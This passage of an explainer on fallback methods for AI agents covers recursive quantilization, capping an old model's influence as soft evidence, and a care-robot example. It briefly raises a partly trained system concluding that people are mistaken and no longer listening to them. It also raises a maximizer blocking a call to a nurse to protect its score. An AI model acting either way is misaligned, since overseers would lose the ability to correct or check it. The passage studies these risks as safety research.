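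In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski has the system choose among question-answering programs. People supply an initial safe distribution over these programs and an initial way to score them. The system quantilizes using both and draws two programs from the result. It asks one for a better safe distribution and the other for a better way of scoring, quantilizes again with their answers, and repeats this until nothing changes.

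Both inputs therefore start from the old model, but both can change. The first round takes people's feedback literally, and later rounds can reinterpret it. For example, a program might conclude that "look after the patient" had always meant the person as well as the body. But Demski acknowledges that a partly trained system could also conclude that people are mistaken about important matters and stop listening to them.

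The main weakness is that the risk can grow with every round, as it does over separate choices. If the first safe distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a catastrophe, q = 0.1, and each round passes its risk on to the next, the upper bound on the risk grows tenfold each round and reaches 100 percent after six. Demski considers whether better programs might detect catastrophes so much more reliably that the risk falls each round. If it started at 1 percent and halved each time, the total would stay below 2 percent, but Demski has no argument that it would fall fast enough.

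Randomness is also a problem, because a badly chosen scoring rule in one round leads to the selection of worse programs for the next. A commenter on the post suggests sampling only small changes to a program that people already trust, and stopping when the system can no longer find an improvement. This makes the first program very important, and it would come from people who still used the old world model. Demski concluded that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point for this project.

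### Treating the old model as limited evidence

In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), Demski asks how a learner should use a model that is wrong but useful. Students benefit from learning Newtonian physics before quantum mechanics, for example. But a powerful learner trained on unlimited data from a simple model will eventually reproduce that model's mistakes.

Demski proposes two changes. First, the learner should treat the old model's claims as soft evidence, which shifts the odds of a claim without making it certain. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 raises a probability from 67 to 80 percent. Second, the old model's total influence should be limited. If each generated example doubled the odds of some hypothesis, twenty examples would multiply the odds by about a million. If the first example instead multiplies them by 2, the next by √2, the next by the square root of that, and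 so on, the total factor never exceeds 4.

Demski connects the problem to ontological crises but does not discuss base distributions. The idea can still apply to an old γ. The robot would start with hypotheses, in the new model's terms, about how carers behave. It would treat the translated γ as soft evidence for some of them, capped at a fixed total, and then learn from what carers actually do.

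Suppose the old γ implies that carers finish the transfer in a new situation, and the designers cap its influence at odds of 100 to 1. If the robot otherwise considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and each new demonstration favors putting the woman back by 2 to 1, seven demonstrations outweigh the old γ. Without a cap, the robot could generate a million examples from γ, and the demonstrations would never outweigh them. Full recordings of carers need no such cap, because only the old labels and unrecorded situations are in doubt.

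This would correct γ over time, but it would not restore the limit of k/q in the meantime. The robot's new base distribution is an average over hypotheses, and a false hypothesis can still give a harmful action far more probability than people would. To restore the limit, the robot would have to use the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives to each action, as in the methods described earlier. Demski's proposal also lacks a precise measure of influence, and Demski doubts that it helps a learner generalize to unfamiliar situations, where a fallback has to work.

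### Comparing and combining fallbacks

| Fallback | Needs an old γ? | Needs an old utility function? | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing | Yes | Yes, unless q = 1 | A cost bound k that still holds |
| Stopping | No | No | A state in which stopping is safe |
| Asking for an action | No | No | A competent mentor who answers in time |
| Worst case over readings | No | Yes, as evidence | The right reading and a reference point |
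| Pessimistic agent | No | No | The true world model being in its set, and β |
| Aiming for a range | Optional | Yes, as metrics | A target that is reachable and safe |
| Original-model evaluation | No | Yes | A link from new predictions to old concepts |
| Recursive quantilization | To start with | To start with | Each round reducing the risk |
| Limited evidence | Yes, as evidence | No, when applied to γ | A cap on the old model's influence |

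The methods that need neither input fail for practical reasons, such as when the woman is in mid-air or the nurse is busy, and the robot can quantilize briefly in those cases. The care robot's force sensor shows whether the sling is carrying a load, and its readings mean the same in both world models. The robot can rank its four options by this reading alone, discard the one that leaves the woman hanging, and sample from the remaining 95 percent of γ. Its expected hidden cost is then at most k/0.95, or about 1.05k. Once she is in the bed or the chair, the robot can stop and call the nurse. It relies on the old γ only for a brief, routine task that carers have done many times.

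Some jobs have no safe stopping point. If the robot is also managing the woman's breathing equipment, it has to keep working until the nurse answers. It should draw a single plan for the whole wait, because the risk compounds if it draws each action separately. With one decision a minute for an hour, separate draws at q = 0.5 could make a harmful sequence up to 2⁶⁰ times as likely as it is among carers.

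The robot also has to let the call to the nurse go through. A maximizer would have a reason to block the call if it expected the nurse's answer to lower its score. If one carer in 10,000 would block it, a robot that draws a single plan at q = 0.5 has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so.
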